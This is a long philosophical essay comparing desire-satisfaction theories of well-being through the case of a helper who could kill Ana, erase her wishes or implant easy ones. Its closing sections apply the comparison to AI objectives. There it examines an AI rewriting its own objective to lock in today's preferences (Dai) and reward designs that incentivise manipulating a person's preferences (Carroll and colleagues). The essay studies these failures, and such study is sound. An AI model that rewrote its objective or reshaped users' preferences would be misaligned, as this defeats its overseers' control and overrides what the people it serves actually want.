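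Popper's principle and the debit model both subtract points for what is bad and add none for what is good, so an empty world gets the best possible score under either. They can differ on whether to empty a world that already has people in it. A painless killing adds no suffering, so under negative utilitarianism nothing counts against it. On the lasting count, each victim's wish to live remains as a debit, so Smart's ruler needs a further reason to use his weapon.

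Under the debit model, killing everyone can score better than letting humanity go on if humanity would otherwise have a long future. Suppose there are 100 people, and killing each of them would leave a debit of 16, as killing Ana would. If nobody kills them, each will leave a debit of only 1 at the end of a normal life, and so will each of the 100 people in every later generation. Using the weapon scores −1,600, while letting humanity go on scores −100 per generation. If there would have been more than 16 generations, including the present one, the weapon scores better. Under the model, the ruler should then use it, even though people in this example satisfy almost all their wishes.

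Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism against Smart by arguing that traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, faces an objection at least as strong. Traditional utilitarianism would approve of killing everyone in a paradise without suffering if slightly happier beings replaced them. Knutsson finds this more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering, because preventing something worse is one of the less objectionable reasons for killing anyone. A debit theorist can make a similar argument against the credit model, which has the problem Hart described.

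This is a fair answer to someone who holds the credit model and thinks Smart's ruler refutes the debit model. It won't persuade anyone who thinks killing is wrong for reasons other than its effect on a total. It also doesn't address the comparison of the three universes, in which the better outcome requires no killing.

### Growing up and taking up a hobby

McMahan raises the objection for people who already exist. If satisfying a desire only ends a privation, then there can be no preference-dependent well-being, and in his view no life could be worth living. He notes that we begin with no desires, acquire only conditional ones at first, and develop categorical ones later. If forming and satisfying categorical desires adds nothing, then an adult with a family, a vocation and many friends is no better off, as far as her preferences go, than she was as an infant.

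Knutsson's own view suggests a reply. He denies that anything has positive value for individuals. When he says that becoming healthier was good for someone, he means only that she would otherwise have been worse off. The bridge is good for Ruth in that sense, because without it she would have a frustrated wish. So the debit model can still distinguish better from worse for a person, and McMahan hasn't shown that the model is contradictory.

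The debit model can't explain why it would be a pity to want almost nothing. As Dietz says, something seems to be seriously lacking in the life of a person who doesn't care about much, but the model implies that such a person is in an enviable position. Kazez goes further and suggests that having certain preferences, say about music or who is president, adds something to a life even when they go unmet.

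Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, says that we benefit someone when we introduce her to a new food or hobby that she comes to love and that has no bad side effects. He explains Parfit's addictive drug, which had looked like good evidence for the debit model, by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A person can merely be disposed to get something, or she can find it genuinely appealing. Heathwood thinks that only the second kind of desire matters to how well her life goes. Parfit's addict seems to take the drug without any enthusiasm, like a man in Warren Quinn's example who is simply disposed to turn on every radio he sees. If that is right, we can explain why the injections do him no good without the debit model.

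But if the addict does find the drug appealing every morning, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him. Since the drug has no side effects and the addict has no worry about supplies, Heathwood thinks the word "addiction" prejudices us, and that the case is closer to finding a new hobby. Not everyone will agree, particularly if the addict wishes he didn't want the drug. Still, the example no longer clearly supports the debit model.

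A debit theorist can try to explain the hobby by an older or more general desire. The man who took up the cello at fifty, for example, wanted company. Someone who had no such wish may still have wanted to go on having a good life, or to find new things to care about.

McMahan answers that the theory loses its content if it appeals to these very general desires. On the debit view, a good life can only consist in satisfying the desires one already has, so the wish to go on having a good life adds nothing to them. He also asks what reason anyone would have to want new desires if satisfying them would do her no good and they might be frustrated.

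This works better against some versions of the reply than others. The cellist's wish for company is not empty, and his quartet satisfied it. A preference utilitarian may also deny that people need a reason for their most basic wants. If Ruth just wants to find new interests, her preference counts like any other, even if it is puzzling by the model's own standards. But the benefit then depends on whether she had the wish beforehand. Suppose two sisters take up the cello and love it equally for thirty years. One had always hoped to find something she loved, and the other had never thought about it. On the debit model, only the first sister gained as far as this wish goes, which is hard to believe.

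Dietz points out that some people, such as newborn babies, carefree teenagers and people who have just had their hearts broken, want little or nothing from the distant future. Yet any of them would seem to benefit greatly from decades of good life. For the baby, it is particularly hard to find an existing desire that those years would satisfy.

McMahan adds that adults keep satisfying their categorical desires, so they need new ones for their lives to keep going well. But he says new desires make someone's life better only if enough psychological continuity survives the change. This limit matters for Ruth's helper, since replacing most of what a person cares about doesn't preserve enough continuity.

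He also thinks that striving is often part of what makes a life good. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who held that a person who can gratify every whim without effort loses an essential ingredient of happiness, and that happiness requires going without some of the things one wants. The debit theorist can answer this better than the hobby example, because striving can serve desires that people already have. If Ana wants to write her book, and not just to have written it, she gets part of what she wants while she works. Russell's remark is also about happiness, which nearly everyone wants anyway.

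On the other side, Dietz offers a reason to give no credit for Kate's red tree. Philosophers often say that beliefs should fit the world, while the world should fit our desires, so getting us to want what we were going to get anyway can look like cheating. But taking away Ruth's wish for a bridge also changes her desires to fit the world, so a debit theorist who relies on this argument should not let removal clear a debit either.

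### Adding happiness to the ledger

Singer replied to the pessimism objection by adding value that doesn't depend on preferences. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought only pleasure had such value, while Singer left open what else might have it. The Peopled Universe has plenty of pleasure, love and knowledge, which can outweigh its debits and make it better than the empty one. The hobby is no longer a problem either, since the pleasure it gives can be good in itself.

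A commenter on Singer's chapter replied that no value is independent of preferences, and that people who would rather have an empty universe have weird preferences. If so, Singer can say that he and most other people prefer the Peopled Universe, but he can't conclude that it would be better. The more widely discussed problem, which Singer conceded, is how to trade off the two values.

McMahan turns the concession into a dilemma. Let $h$ be the amount of preference-independent value in a new person's life, and let $f$ be the combined strength of the preferences that will go unmet in it. Let $k$ be the amount of preference-independent value needed to make up for one unit of frustration. Creating the person then changes the total by

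$$h - kf$$

Suppose $h$ is 12 and $f$ is 4 for each of several possible people, who can exist only if somebody kills Ana. Her wish to live has a strength of 8, and the rest of her life would contain 10 units of happiness. If we ignore her other wishes, killing her costs $8k + 10$. The number of new people who would outweigh her depends on $k$:

| $k$ | Value of each new life | Cost of killing Ana | New people needed to outweigh it |
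|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 26 | 7 |
| 2.9 | 0.4 | 33.2 | 84 |
| 3 | 0 | 34 | No number is enough |
| 4 | −4 | 42 | No number is enough |

Giving more weight to frustrated preferences protects Ana better, but it also lowers the value of each new life. If the weight is high enough that no number of new lives could outweigh her, then creating any of them has no positive value. Even setting $k$ at 4 wouldn't protect her from a group of much happier people, because a large enough $h$ makes the value of each new life positive again.

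To make Ana safe from replacement by any number of happy people, Singer would have to give frustrated preferences lexical priority, meaning that no amount of happiness could make up for one. But everyone who comes into existence will have some frustrated preferences, so it would always be wrong, other things being equal, to create anyone. As McMahan puts it, if the second kind of value can outweigh frustrated preferences, persons are replaceable, and if it never can, the view entails antinatalism, the pessimism Singer added that value to avoid.

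Giving lexical priority only to the preferences of people who will exist whatever we do would not fully solve the problem. Ana's wish to live would outrank any number of new people, and a new person's happiness could still outweigh her own frustrations. But a couple's faint wish for a child would also outrank any amount of misery in the child's life. Weakening the priority avoids that result, but then enough happy new people could again outweigh Ana's wish to live.

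McMahan suggests that Singer could have adopted a view roughly like this weaker one. It drops the debit model, counts satisfying existing people's preferences as a positive good, and ranks reasons to satisfy them above impersonal reasons. He grants that even this view, if it stayed purely utilitarian, would permit killing an innocent person for the sake of enough well-off newcomers. His own solution is a constraint against killing that applies even when killing would produce the better outcome.

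The dilemma is therefore most damaging to someone who wants a theory of value alone to protect Ana. Singer had already said in his online replies that credits can outweigh debits, so he seems to have been willing to accept replaceability in some cases. He later wrote in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (2025) that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of combining the two values. His excuse for the awkward combination was that he had begun to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time the third edition was due at the publisher.

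### Thirst, trapped miners and Ana's book

McMahan grants that the debit model fits thirst, but whether a desire is conditional doesn't quite explain whether it fits the model. A taste for a new dish is conditional, since a person wants to eat the dish only if she is still alive, yet Heathwood's friend seems to gain from acquiring the taste. Other desires fit the model without being conditional. Suppose a woman hears on the news that some miners are trapped underground. She wants them to get out whether or not she lives to see it, and they do. She is hardly better off than if she had never heard about them.

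It may be more useful to ask whether the desire is a response to something bad. A thirsty person is uncomfortable, and the miners are in danger. In both cases the best outcome is that the trouble ends, and it would have been just as good if the trouble had never started. Somebody who loves the cello isn't responding to any such trouble.

Even when a desire is a response to something bad, removing it isn't always as good as satisfying it. A pill that safely ended someone's thirst and her body's need for water would be as good as a drink, apart from the pleasure of drinking. But a pill that made the woman stop caring about the miners would not be as good for her as their rescue, even from her own point of view. Her wish fits the debit model, but removing the wish shouldn't cancel the debit. Ana's wish to finish her book fits both premises poorly, since finishing it seems better for her than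 never having wanted to write, and a pill that made her lose interest would leave her without something she had good reason to want.

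## Which theories of value rank satisfying a preference above removing it?

The credit model, which Heathwood describes as the simplest form of the desire theory, ranks finishing Ana's book above making her lose interest in it. But it can also rank giving someone new wishes above satisfying the ones they already have, as it did with Ruth.

### The credit model and easy wishes

Ana wishes to finish her book, see her sister and go on living, and these wishes have strengths of 5, 3 and 8. Suppose that serving her is certain to work and that only the wishes she holds afterwards count. An easy wish is one that is satisfied as soon as someone forms it, like Kate's wish for a red tree.

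| What the helper does | Credit score |
|---|---|
| Serves her | 16 |
| Kills her | 0 |
| Erases the first two wishes | 8 |
| Leaves both wishes unmet | 0 |
| Replaces both with easy wishes of the same strength | 16 |
| Leaves both unmet and gives her twenty easy wishes of strength 1 | 20 |

Serving Ana scores higher than killing her or erasing her wishes, whereas the debit model with the current count ranked all three equally. But killing her ties with neglecting her, and would score higher than neglect if her two unmet wishes were any stronger. Replacing the two wishes ties with serving her, so the choice between them may depend on cost.

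Giving her twenty easy wishes scores highest, though she gets neither her book nor her sister's visit. If the helper could do everything, he would serve her and also give her the easy wishes, for a score of 36. But his time is limited, and serving her takes two years and adds 16 points, while a pill might add more in an afternoon.

The lasting count doesn't solve this. If lost wishes stay on the account, killing Ana scores −16 and erasing her two wishes scores 0, but giving her the easy wishes still scores 20, because the helper hasn't removed anything.

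John Rawls made a similar complaint in 1982 about utilitarians who base value on desire. He said their view requires people to be ready to give up their attachments and loyalties whenever doing so promises more satisfaction overall. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, discusses an example from Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Somebody offers him a pill that would replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would raise his lifetime well-being.

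If more satisfaction is always better for him, he should take the pill. The post adds that most utilitarians would in principle have to make him take it against his will, if nobody else were affected and there were no indirect reasons against it. A utilitarian can answer that forcing pills on people destroys trust, and that nobody could be sure the pill would work. The post grants that these are good practical reasons, but they don't explain why the pill would be bad for the man even if it worked.

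### Barry's distinction

Brian Barry answered Rawls in 1989. As Dietz recounts, Barry thought Rawls had assumed that "satisfying desires is valuable" means people should have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry preferred to read it as meaning that it is good for people to get the things they actually want. He adapted a slogan from population ethics, where some philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Barry favoured making desires satisfied but was neutral about making satisfied desires.

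Dietz calls a theory "proactive" if it implies that acquiring new satisfied desires benefits a person, and "reactive" if it implies that it does not. The credit model is proactive. A reactive theory gives the helper no points for Ana's twenty easy wishes.

One argument for the reactive view is that what is good for a person ought to suit her. Connie Rosati points out that hypnosis, or an operation by a mad neurosurgeon, could make someone care about all sorts of things. Those things would suit her new desires, but only because somebody had altered her to suit them. An argument against the reactive view is that giving Ana a new wish that nobody can satisfy seems to harm her. If so, there is some reason to say that giving her a new wish that somebody will satisfy benefits her.

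Dietz thinks the debit model misses the point of the reactive view, although it looks like a reactive theory because it gives no credit for new satisfied desires. He notes that the case for the reactive view was not pessimistic about life, whereas the debit model is very pessimistic. He also thinks the model has the wrong structure. A hedonist believes that people do well by collecting a certain state, pleasure, whether or not they want it. The credit model likewise treats satisfaction as a state to collect, and the debit model treats frustration as a state to avoid. On the reactive view, there is no such state to collect or avoid, and what matters is whatever people already want.

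This helps explain why the debit model makes removal tempting. Frustration consists of a wish and a world that doesn't match it, so someone who only wants to end frustration can change either one. But Ana wants to finish her book. Being free of frustration about it is a different aim, and she may not have it at all.

### Choosing which wishes to count

Dietz looks for a theory that treats satisfaction as a real benefit without also counting the creation of satisfied desires as a benefit. He tests each candidate on the woman hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. A good theory should imply that the hypnosis doesn't benefit her, but that getting the book does once she wants it. It should also imply that a bystander who knows the hypnosis is coming and can't prevent it benefits her if he orders the book in advance so that it arrives when she wants it.

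Refusing to count desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis, would imply that getting the book does the woman no good even after she has come to want it. The helper could also still raise Ana's score by giving her new wishes in an acceptable way, such as playing her cello music until she loved it. Counting what people would want after informed reflection doesn't help either, because once the woman wants the book, she may well keep wanting it however carefully she reflects.

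Counting only the wishes a person has when the decision is made works better in Ana's case. The helper lists her three wishes before he acts and scores every outcome by that list.

| What the helper does | Credit score | Debit score |
|---|---|---|
| Serves her | 16 | 0 |
| Kills her | −16 | −16 |
| Erases the first two wishes | 0 | −8 |
| Leaves both wishes unmet | 0 | −8 |
| Leaves both unmet and gives her twenty easy wishes | 0 | −8 |

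Serving Ana comes first in both columns, killing her comes last, and the other three options tie. The two models always agree when the same wishes count in every outcome, so someone who fixes in advance which wishes count can avoid the dispute between them.

The drawback is that the list leaves out everything Ana will come to want later. Dietz gives the example of saving money, which is good for a person if she will want the money more in future, even if she doesn't care about that now. Similarly, the bystander who orders the book early gets no credit, because the woman doesn't want it yet. Self-sacrifice is also a problem for the theory. If what is best for Ana is whatever she now wants most on the whole, and what she wants most is to give up everything for her sister, then giving it up is no sacrifice.

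Another candidate, actualism, scores every possible outcome by the desires the person has in the outcome that actually happens. Suppose the hypnotist makes the woman want the book and then buys it for her. Actualism implies that buying the book benefits her but hypnotising her adds nothing, because her actual desire for the book would still have been satisfied if he had bought it without hypnotising her. Dietz finds this hard to believe, because a book she didn't want would have done her no good. He also cites Eden Lin's point that, under actualism, someone could count as well off in a possible world where all her desires in that world are frustrated.

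Actualism has a further problem in Ana's case if the helper has to bring about the objects of her new wishes, as someone had to paint Kate's tree. Suppose he neglects Ana's old wishes, gives her twenty new ones, and brings about their objects. All these wishes are now actual, and his choice scores 8 − 8 + 20 = 20. By the same wishes, serving her would have scored 16 − 20 = −4, since nobody would have brought about the twenty objects. But if he serves her, only her three original wishes are actual, so serving her scores 16 and the alternative scores 0. Whichever he chooses will have been the correct choice, so the theory gives him no guidance beforehand.

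Dietz himself proposes leaving out any desire whose existence depends on what the person making the judgment does at that moment. The helper can't count Ana's twenty easy wishes as a reason to give them to her, because she will have them only if he gives them to her. Wishes that she will form whatever he does still count, so he has a reason to help her save. The bystander can also count the hypnotised woman's desire, since he has no control over it.

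But how well off someone is now depends on whose point of view we take. The easy wishes do Ana no good from the helper's point of view, but they make her better off from her own, and also from her sister's if her sister has no say in the matter. Dietz calls this "a weird kind of paternalism". It also conflicts with the main motive for the reactive view, which was to respect how things look to the person herself. Like the earlier restriction on Ana's further wishes, the proposal also gives the helper no reason not to inject Ana with a craving that nobody can satisfy.

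The forum post suggests a compromise in which both kinds of reason count, but new desires must bring a larger gain to justify neglecting old ones. Suppose new wishes count for a quarter of their strength. Twenty easy wishes are then worth 5 points, so serving Ana scores much higher. But 65 easy wishes would be worth 16.25 points, so the helper could still score higher by neglecting her old wishes and giving her that many new ones.

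### Reasons that come from the things desired

People's reasons can naturally depend on their situation, whereas it is odd for Ana's well-being to depend on who is asking. Dorsey (2019) uses this difference in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*. He accepts that changing a person's desires can make her life go as well as satisfying them would, but denies that it gives her the same reason to act. On his view, a person has a self-interested reason to do something if it would promote what she would desire whether or not she did it.

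Dorsey's main example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests if she took them. She could instead take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks she ought, in her own interest, to take the tests. Before she chooses, she wants to be an astronaut, and the pill would not help her become one.

Dorsey's rule covers a person's reasons about her own life, but Dietz notes that it extends naturally to reasons for helping others. The helper considers what Ana wants independently of anything he might do to her. Serving her promotes all three things she wants, and killing her promotes none. Erasing her wishes for the book and the visit promotes neither, and if he gives her new wishes that are easy to satisfy, those don't count against her old ones. The rule therefore ranks serving her above every shortcut,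 without any claim about whether a satisfied wish is worth more than an absent one.

Dietz objects to the gap Dorsey sees between reasons and well-being. In a variant of another example from Arneson, a man can pursue Olympic success with mixed results or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey holds that the man has reason to refuse the pill even though it would make him better off, and says it would be "a terrible tragedy" for the man to be content with shuffleboard. Dietz replies that anyone who thinks this presumably also thinks the pill would make the man worse off. If so, the example does not support the idea that people can have self-interested reasons to choose what is worse for them.

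Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, doubts the verdict about Faith as well. He changes the example so that thinking a little longer, instead of taking a pill, would make Faith prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey's rule seems to imply that she should stop thinking and become an astronaut, which is hard to accept. Heathwood suspects that the original example is persuasive partly because people dislike mind-altering pills and partly because they think becoming an astronaut is a greater achievement.

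Heathwood therefore offers a plainer case, in which Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey. Riesen has no long-standing preference and has fully imagined both options. He now prefers white, but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will be permanently happy with whichever he picks. Heathwood says it doesn't matter, as far as Riesen's interests go, whether he picks white now or thinks longer and picks grey. Heathwood concludes that changing one's desires to fit the world is just as reasonable as changing the world to fit one's desires.

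Riesen is a good counterexample to a rule that always gives a person more reason to follow her present desires. He is less helpful for deciding what someone may do to Ana, because he changes his own mind by thinking, while the helper changes Ana's without asking her. Her dislike of the pill also matters in her case, since it is one of the desires the helper would override. Heathwood's argument is about self-interest, so he can consistently hold that the helper wrongs Ana by drugging her, but he would have to explain the wrong by something other than a loss to her well-being.

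Dietz suggests that a person may have a reason to be true to herself, and that other people may have a reason to respect her autonomy. Neither reason depends on how well off she would be. He warns that both must be balanced against her well-being, so a large enough gain in satisfaction could outweigh them.

Dorsey's rule also has a drawback. Heathwood reports that in a later book, *A Theory of Prudence*, Dorsey counts what a person wanted in the past as much as what she wants now. The boy who wanted to drive trains at six would then still have some reason to drive one at forty. Someone could keep the rule about choice and drop the claim about the past, but would then need another explanation of why Ana's wishes should still count after they are erased.

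### Satisfied and absent wishes that can't be ranked

Handfield's view that a satisfied desire and an absent one are incommensurate has different consequences from the view that they are equally good. If two options are equally good, any small improvement to one makes it the better option, but this isn't true of incommensurate ones. Someone who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music usually still can't rank them after the orchestra offers another £10 a year.

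Under the debit model, serving Ana and erasing her wishes were tied, so a small saving in money was enough to decide between them. On Handfield's view, the saving wouldn't decide it, but serving her isn't better than erasing her wishes either. As far as the value of the outcomes goes, the helper may do either.

The forum post makes this objection to incomparability in general, without discussing Handfield. If we can't compare a person's old attitudes with the ones she would have after manipulation, we have no reason either to manipulate her or to prevent the manipulation. Arneson draws this conclusion about his own pill, saying that if a friend took it by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

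Incommensurability therefore favors neither satisfying a preference nor removing it, and in some circumstances removal may still be better. If a frustrated wish is worse than none, it is better to remove Ruth's wish when a flood makes her bridge impossible. The same assumption complicates any attempt to satisfy Ana's wishes that might fail, since failure would be worse than erasing them and success would be incommensurable with erasing them. The helper would need a further rule for deciding whether to take that risk.

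Like Singer's and Fehige's claims, Handfield's is compatible with treating a desire that somebody had and lost differently from one that never formed. Under the lasting count, Ana's erased wishes are still unmet, so erasing them is worse than satisfying them. Wishes that never formed would remain incommensurate with satisfied ones. On this combined view, the helper may not erase Ana's wishes and gets no credit for implanting easy ones. The view leaves a perfectly satisfied life and an empty one unranked rather than equal, but the satisfied life is still not better, which some people will find too little to say for a good life.

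The philosopher John Broome worries that neutrality of this kind is "greedy". If adding something makes an outcome neither better nor worse, it may also cancel the badness of whatever comes with it. Suppose the helper neglects Ana's book and her sister's visit but gives her twenty easy wishes. The neglect is bad and the new wishes are neutral, so together they should be bad. But because the outcomes differ in which wishes exist, they might be impossible to rank, and the neglect would no longer count as making things worse. Handfield argues that his view avoids this problem. If he is right, combining it with the lasting count gives one of the better alternatives to the debit model.

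### Getting what one is averse to

All the theories so far treat an unmet wish as bad, or at least as a failure to do what the person wants. Shelly Kagan doubts that an unmet wish is bad in itself. If Ana doesn't see her sister, she may miss a benefit without suffering a harm. If he is right, a frustrated wish is worth no less than an absent one, and the helper gains nothing by removing it.

*Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (Heathwood, 2022) compares two people on a cloudy day. The one who wants sunshine seems worse off than the one who doesn't care about the weather. The second person is at zero, so the first must be below it. That supports the frustration view, on which not getting what one wants is bad in itself. But someone who wants sunshine usually also dislikes the cloud, and Heathwood notes that this dislike could explain the difference instead. On this aversion view, getting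 what one is averse to is bad, but merely lacking what one wants is not.

The two views differ only if wanting something is different from being averse to its absence. Wayne Sumner thinks they are the same. Kelley replies in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?* with an example from Timothy Schroeder. If you want Adam to be on time, you are delighted when he is, but if you are averse to his being late, you are relieved. Heathwood adds that a very simple creature might dislike a taste but be unable to think of the taste's absence, so it couldn't want that absence. He allows that if a desire is only a disposition to act, as economists often assume, there is no difference.

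Kelley's main argument is that nothing should count as bad for a person unless she has a negative attitude towards it. Desire theorists already think that knowledge of insects doesn't benefit someone who doesn't care about it, and Kelley thinks they should treat harms the same way. In his example, Jason has always wanted to be an architect and learns that he never will be. That seems bad for Jason if he minds. But if he still wants to be an architect and is completely at peace with not being one, Kelley thinks he has missed a benefit but hasn't been harmed.

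Suppose Ana is like the peaceful Jason and doesn't mind going without her book or her sister's visit. Alternatively, suppose she is averse to going without them, with strengths of 5 and 3. Erasing a wish in this example also erases the matching aversion. The current count then gives these scores:

| What the helper does | She doesn't mind | She does mind |
|---|---|---|
| Serves her | 16 | 16 |
| Kills her | 0 | 0 |
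| Erases the first two wishes | 8 | 8 |
| Leaves both wishes unmet | 8 | 0 |
| Leaves both unmet and gives her twenty easy wishes | 28 | 20 |

Under the aversion view, if Ana doesn't mind her wishes going unmet, erasing them scores no higher than leaving them alone. If she does mind, erasing them again scores higher than neglect, but only because it removes her aversions. A helper could get the same 8 points by leaving her wishes in place and making her stop minding, so the view tempts the helper to remove her dislikes instead of her wishes. It also doesn't discourage a helper from giving her wishes that are easy to satisfy, because a satisfied wish still earns credit.

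Heathwood's other examples suggest that the debit model may be right about aversions. He sometimes feels the tag of his shirt on his neck and dislikes it. When he doesn't feel it, he is no better off than he would be if he didn't care about the feeling. So when a person avoids something they are averse to, they are no better off than if they had no aversion to it, which is what the debit model claims about a satisfied wish. People may have mistaken a fair account of aversions for an account of all desires, which would explain why the debit model fits thirst and the trapped miners better than Ana's book.

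This would narrow the problem without solving it. Making Heathwood stop minding the tag may be as good as cutting it out, but making the woman stop caring about the miners with a pill was a poor substitute for rescuing them.

Heathwood's support for the aversion view is tentative, partly because one case seems to count against it. A passenger on a train to St Andrews hears a rumour of free Belhaven beer, which he loves. The rumour is false, but he isn't at all disappointed. It still seems slightly worse for him to want the beer and not get it than never to have wanted it. Heathwood suggests that we may be imagining some disappointment even though the case rules it out, but he admits that reasonable people can disagree.

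In *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, Fanciullo objects that the view can't explain why disappointment itself is bad. If the only bad thing is getting what one is averse to, then disappointment is bad because people are averse to feeling it. But Fanciullo holds that noticing something one is averse to produces anxiety. That anxiety is also bad, so a further aversion is needed to explain why, and so on without end. The regress requires that noticing something unwelcome always produces anxiety, which seems doubtful for a minor disappointment about dinner. A theorist could also avoid the regress by counting bad feelings as bad in themselves. That would give the helper a reason to spare Ana disappointment, but he could still do so by making her lose interest in the book.

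### Constraints against killing

Someone can add McMahan's constraint against killing to the debit model, the credit model or any other score. McMahan would also constrain harming. Both constraints protect only people who haven't made themselves liable to be harmed or killed, for example by attacking someone.

McMahan thinks that constraints can give way in extreme conditions, and that they are stronger for beings with higher moral status, which he thinks depends on psychological capacities. Even a weak constraint would stop the helper from killing Ana to gain 0.8 points under the debit score when serving her might fail. A helper who could prevent enormous debits by killing her is a harder case, because a bad enough scoring rule can make the gain look extreme when nothing of value is at stake, as the debit score does for emptying the world. So the constraint works best when the score used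 with it is roughly right.

A constraint against killing also doesn't forbid letting people die. If Ana fell ill, a helper with a debit objective and the current count would gain by withholding her medicine, without violating the constraint. He needs a positive reason to keep her alive, which has to come from the score or a duty to rescue.

It is less clear whether a constraint against harming covers alteration. On the current count, erasing Ana's two unmet wishes improves her score under both the debit and the credit model, so neither model counts it as a harm to her. To rule it out, we need either another account of harm or a separate constraint against changing people's minds without their consent. According to the forum post, such additions are odd because, if the change would be better for Ana, it is unclear for whose sake the helper refrains. The post also points out that a constraint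 on one's own conduct gives no reason to stop somebody else from manipulating her, though she would presumably want that prevented just as much.

These objections carry less weight if Ana's consent matters for a reason other than her well-being. People commonly think they may refuse even a treatment that would benefit them, and that a doctor who ignores the refusal wrongs them. Someone who thinks this about surgery can say the same about a pill that changes what Ana wants. But anyone who relies on this requirement of consent concedes that the scoring rule can't explain what is wrong with removing her wishes.

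The table assumes the current count unless a row says otherwise.

| Theory | Blocks killing Ana? | Blocks altering her wishes? | Blocks implanting easy wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit model | No | No | Yes |
| Credit model | Only while her satisfied wishes outweigh her unmet ones, and no better-off replacement is possible | Blocks erasing but not replacing | No |
| Only wishes held at the time of the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
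| Only actual wishes, past ones included | Yes | Blocks erasing, but not always replacing | Not always |
| Only wishes that don't depend on the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes for the helper, no for an onlooker |
| Dorsey's rule, extended to helping others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handfield's view | No, but doesn't recommend it | No, but doesn't recommend it | Gives no credit for it |
| Handfield's view with the lasting count | Yes | Yes | Gives no credit for it |
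| Aversion view | Only while her satisfied wishes outweigh what she is averse to | Blocks erasing wishes but not aversions | No |
| Constraint against killing, added to any score | Yes, except in extreme conditions | Only if altering her counts as harm | No, unless the score does |

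## Which objectives for an AI close off this shortcut?

In the comparison of theories, scoring every outcome by Ana's wishes at the time of the helper's decision ruled out killing her, altering her and giving her easy wishes. Dai proposed a similar rule for an AI in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*. A helper who makes a single decision can list the wishes once and keep to the list, but an AI that runs for decades makes many decisions, and the people who exist change between them.

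### Counting the people who exist now

Dai's repaired objective is

$$U'(w) = \sum_{p \in P(T)} u_p(w)$$

This is his original formula, except that the sum now covers $P(T)$, the people who exist at the time $T$ when the AI decides. Ana stays in the sum whatever the AI does to her next, and no replacement for her ever enters it. The score therefore counts against killing her, without a separate prohibition. The AI can still give her information or argue with her, if that serves what she now wants.

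The difficulty is that $T$ moves. Suppose everyone in Ruth's village wants the new bridge to stand for good, with a combined strength of 10. In ninety years they will all be dead, and the villagers of that time will want the river clear of bridges, with a combined strength of 25. An AI with Dai's objective would then pull the bridge down. By today's list that demolition is a loss of 10, and today's AI can see it coming. It can avoid the loss by rewriting its own objective as

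$$U''(w) = \sum_{p \in P(T_0)} u_p(w)$$

where $T_0$ is the date of the rewrite and never changes. The bridge then stays up whatever later villagers want. Dai calls this a time inconsistency, because the same rule gives conflicting rankings at different dates, and the AI can do better by today's ranking if it stops itself from using tomorrow's.

A commenter replied that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself like this. The phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when an objective depends on the date. $U'$ can rank histories differently at each date, whereas $U''$ always ranks them the same way, so an AI that was really following $U'$ would not accept $U''$ as a substitute.

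Whether this answers Dai depends on how the AI judges the distant future. If it judges all of history by the preferences of today's people, as his formula does, the rewrite scores better and the objection fails. If it judges each period by the preferences of the people alive then, it has no reason to rewrite anything. But then it has a reason to influence who is alive and what they want, which is the problem Dai was trying to fix. The designers could prevent the AI from editing its objective, but an AI using today's preferences could still build a bridge that nobody could ever pull down.

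Dai doubted that utilitarians would want the people alive at some arbitrary date to decide the whole future. Another commenter was less worried, because many people alive now care about those who come later. But that helps later people only as much as present people care about them. Dai also mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's approach, which counts the preferences of past, future and merely possible people. But a commenter pointed out that if the AI gave equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences, they would all cancel out, because each set has an exact opposite.

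### Judging a change by the preferences before it

Ana's own preferences will change too, even if nobody is born or dies. Carroll and colleagues modeled this formally by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI moves step by step through states of the world and a single reward function gives it points for each step. They added a set $\Theta$ of possible "cognitive states" for a person, which include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions affect both the person's next cognitive state and the next state of the world.

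The same step can therefore earn different scores depending on when the person judges it. Over $H$ steps, the total is

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the AI's action. To turn this into an objective, a designer has to decide which $\theta$ goes into the formula. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | How it can fail |
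|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards manipulation even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences, and can still reward changing her |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Can't improve on how she would have developed, and can still reward changing her |
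| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Rewards tricks that work at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers think correct | Somebody has to pick the set, and it can still reward changing her |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | May permit nothing except inaction |

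The current count is close to final reward, since it measures Ana's situation against whatever wishes she ends up with. The running total is close to real-time reward, and a list of the wishes she holds at the time of the decision is close to initial reward.

Initial reward can stop an AI from manipulating someone, but it can also make the AI preserve whatever preferences he had when it learned them. In the example of the man whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, he starts out never wanting to see such material, so an AI with this objective leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the material, and if he recovers by himself, it will convert him back. Learning his preferences again from time to time may not help, because by then he may ask to stay as he is.

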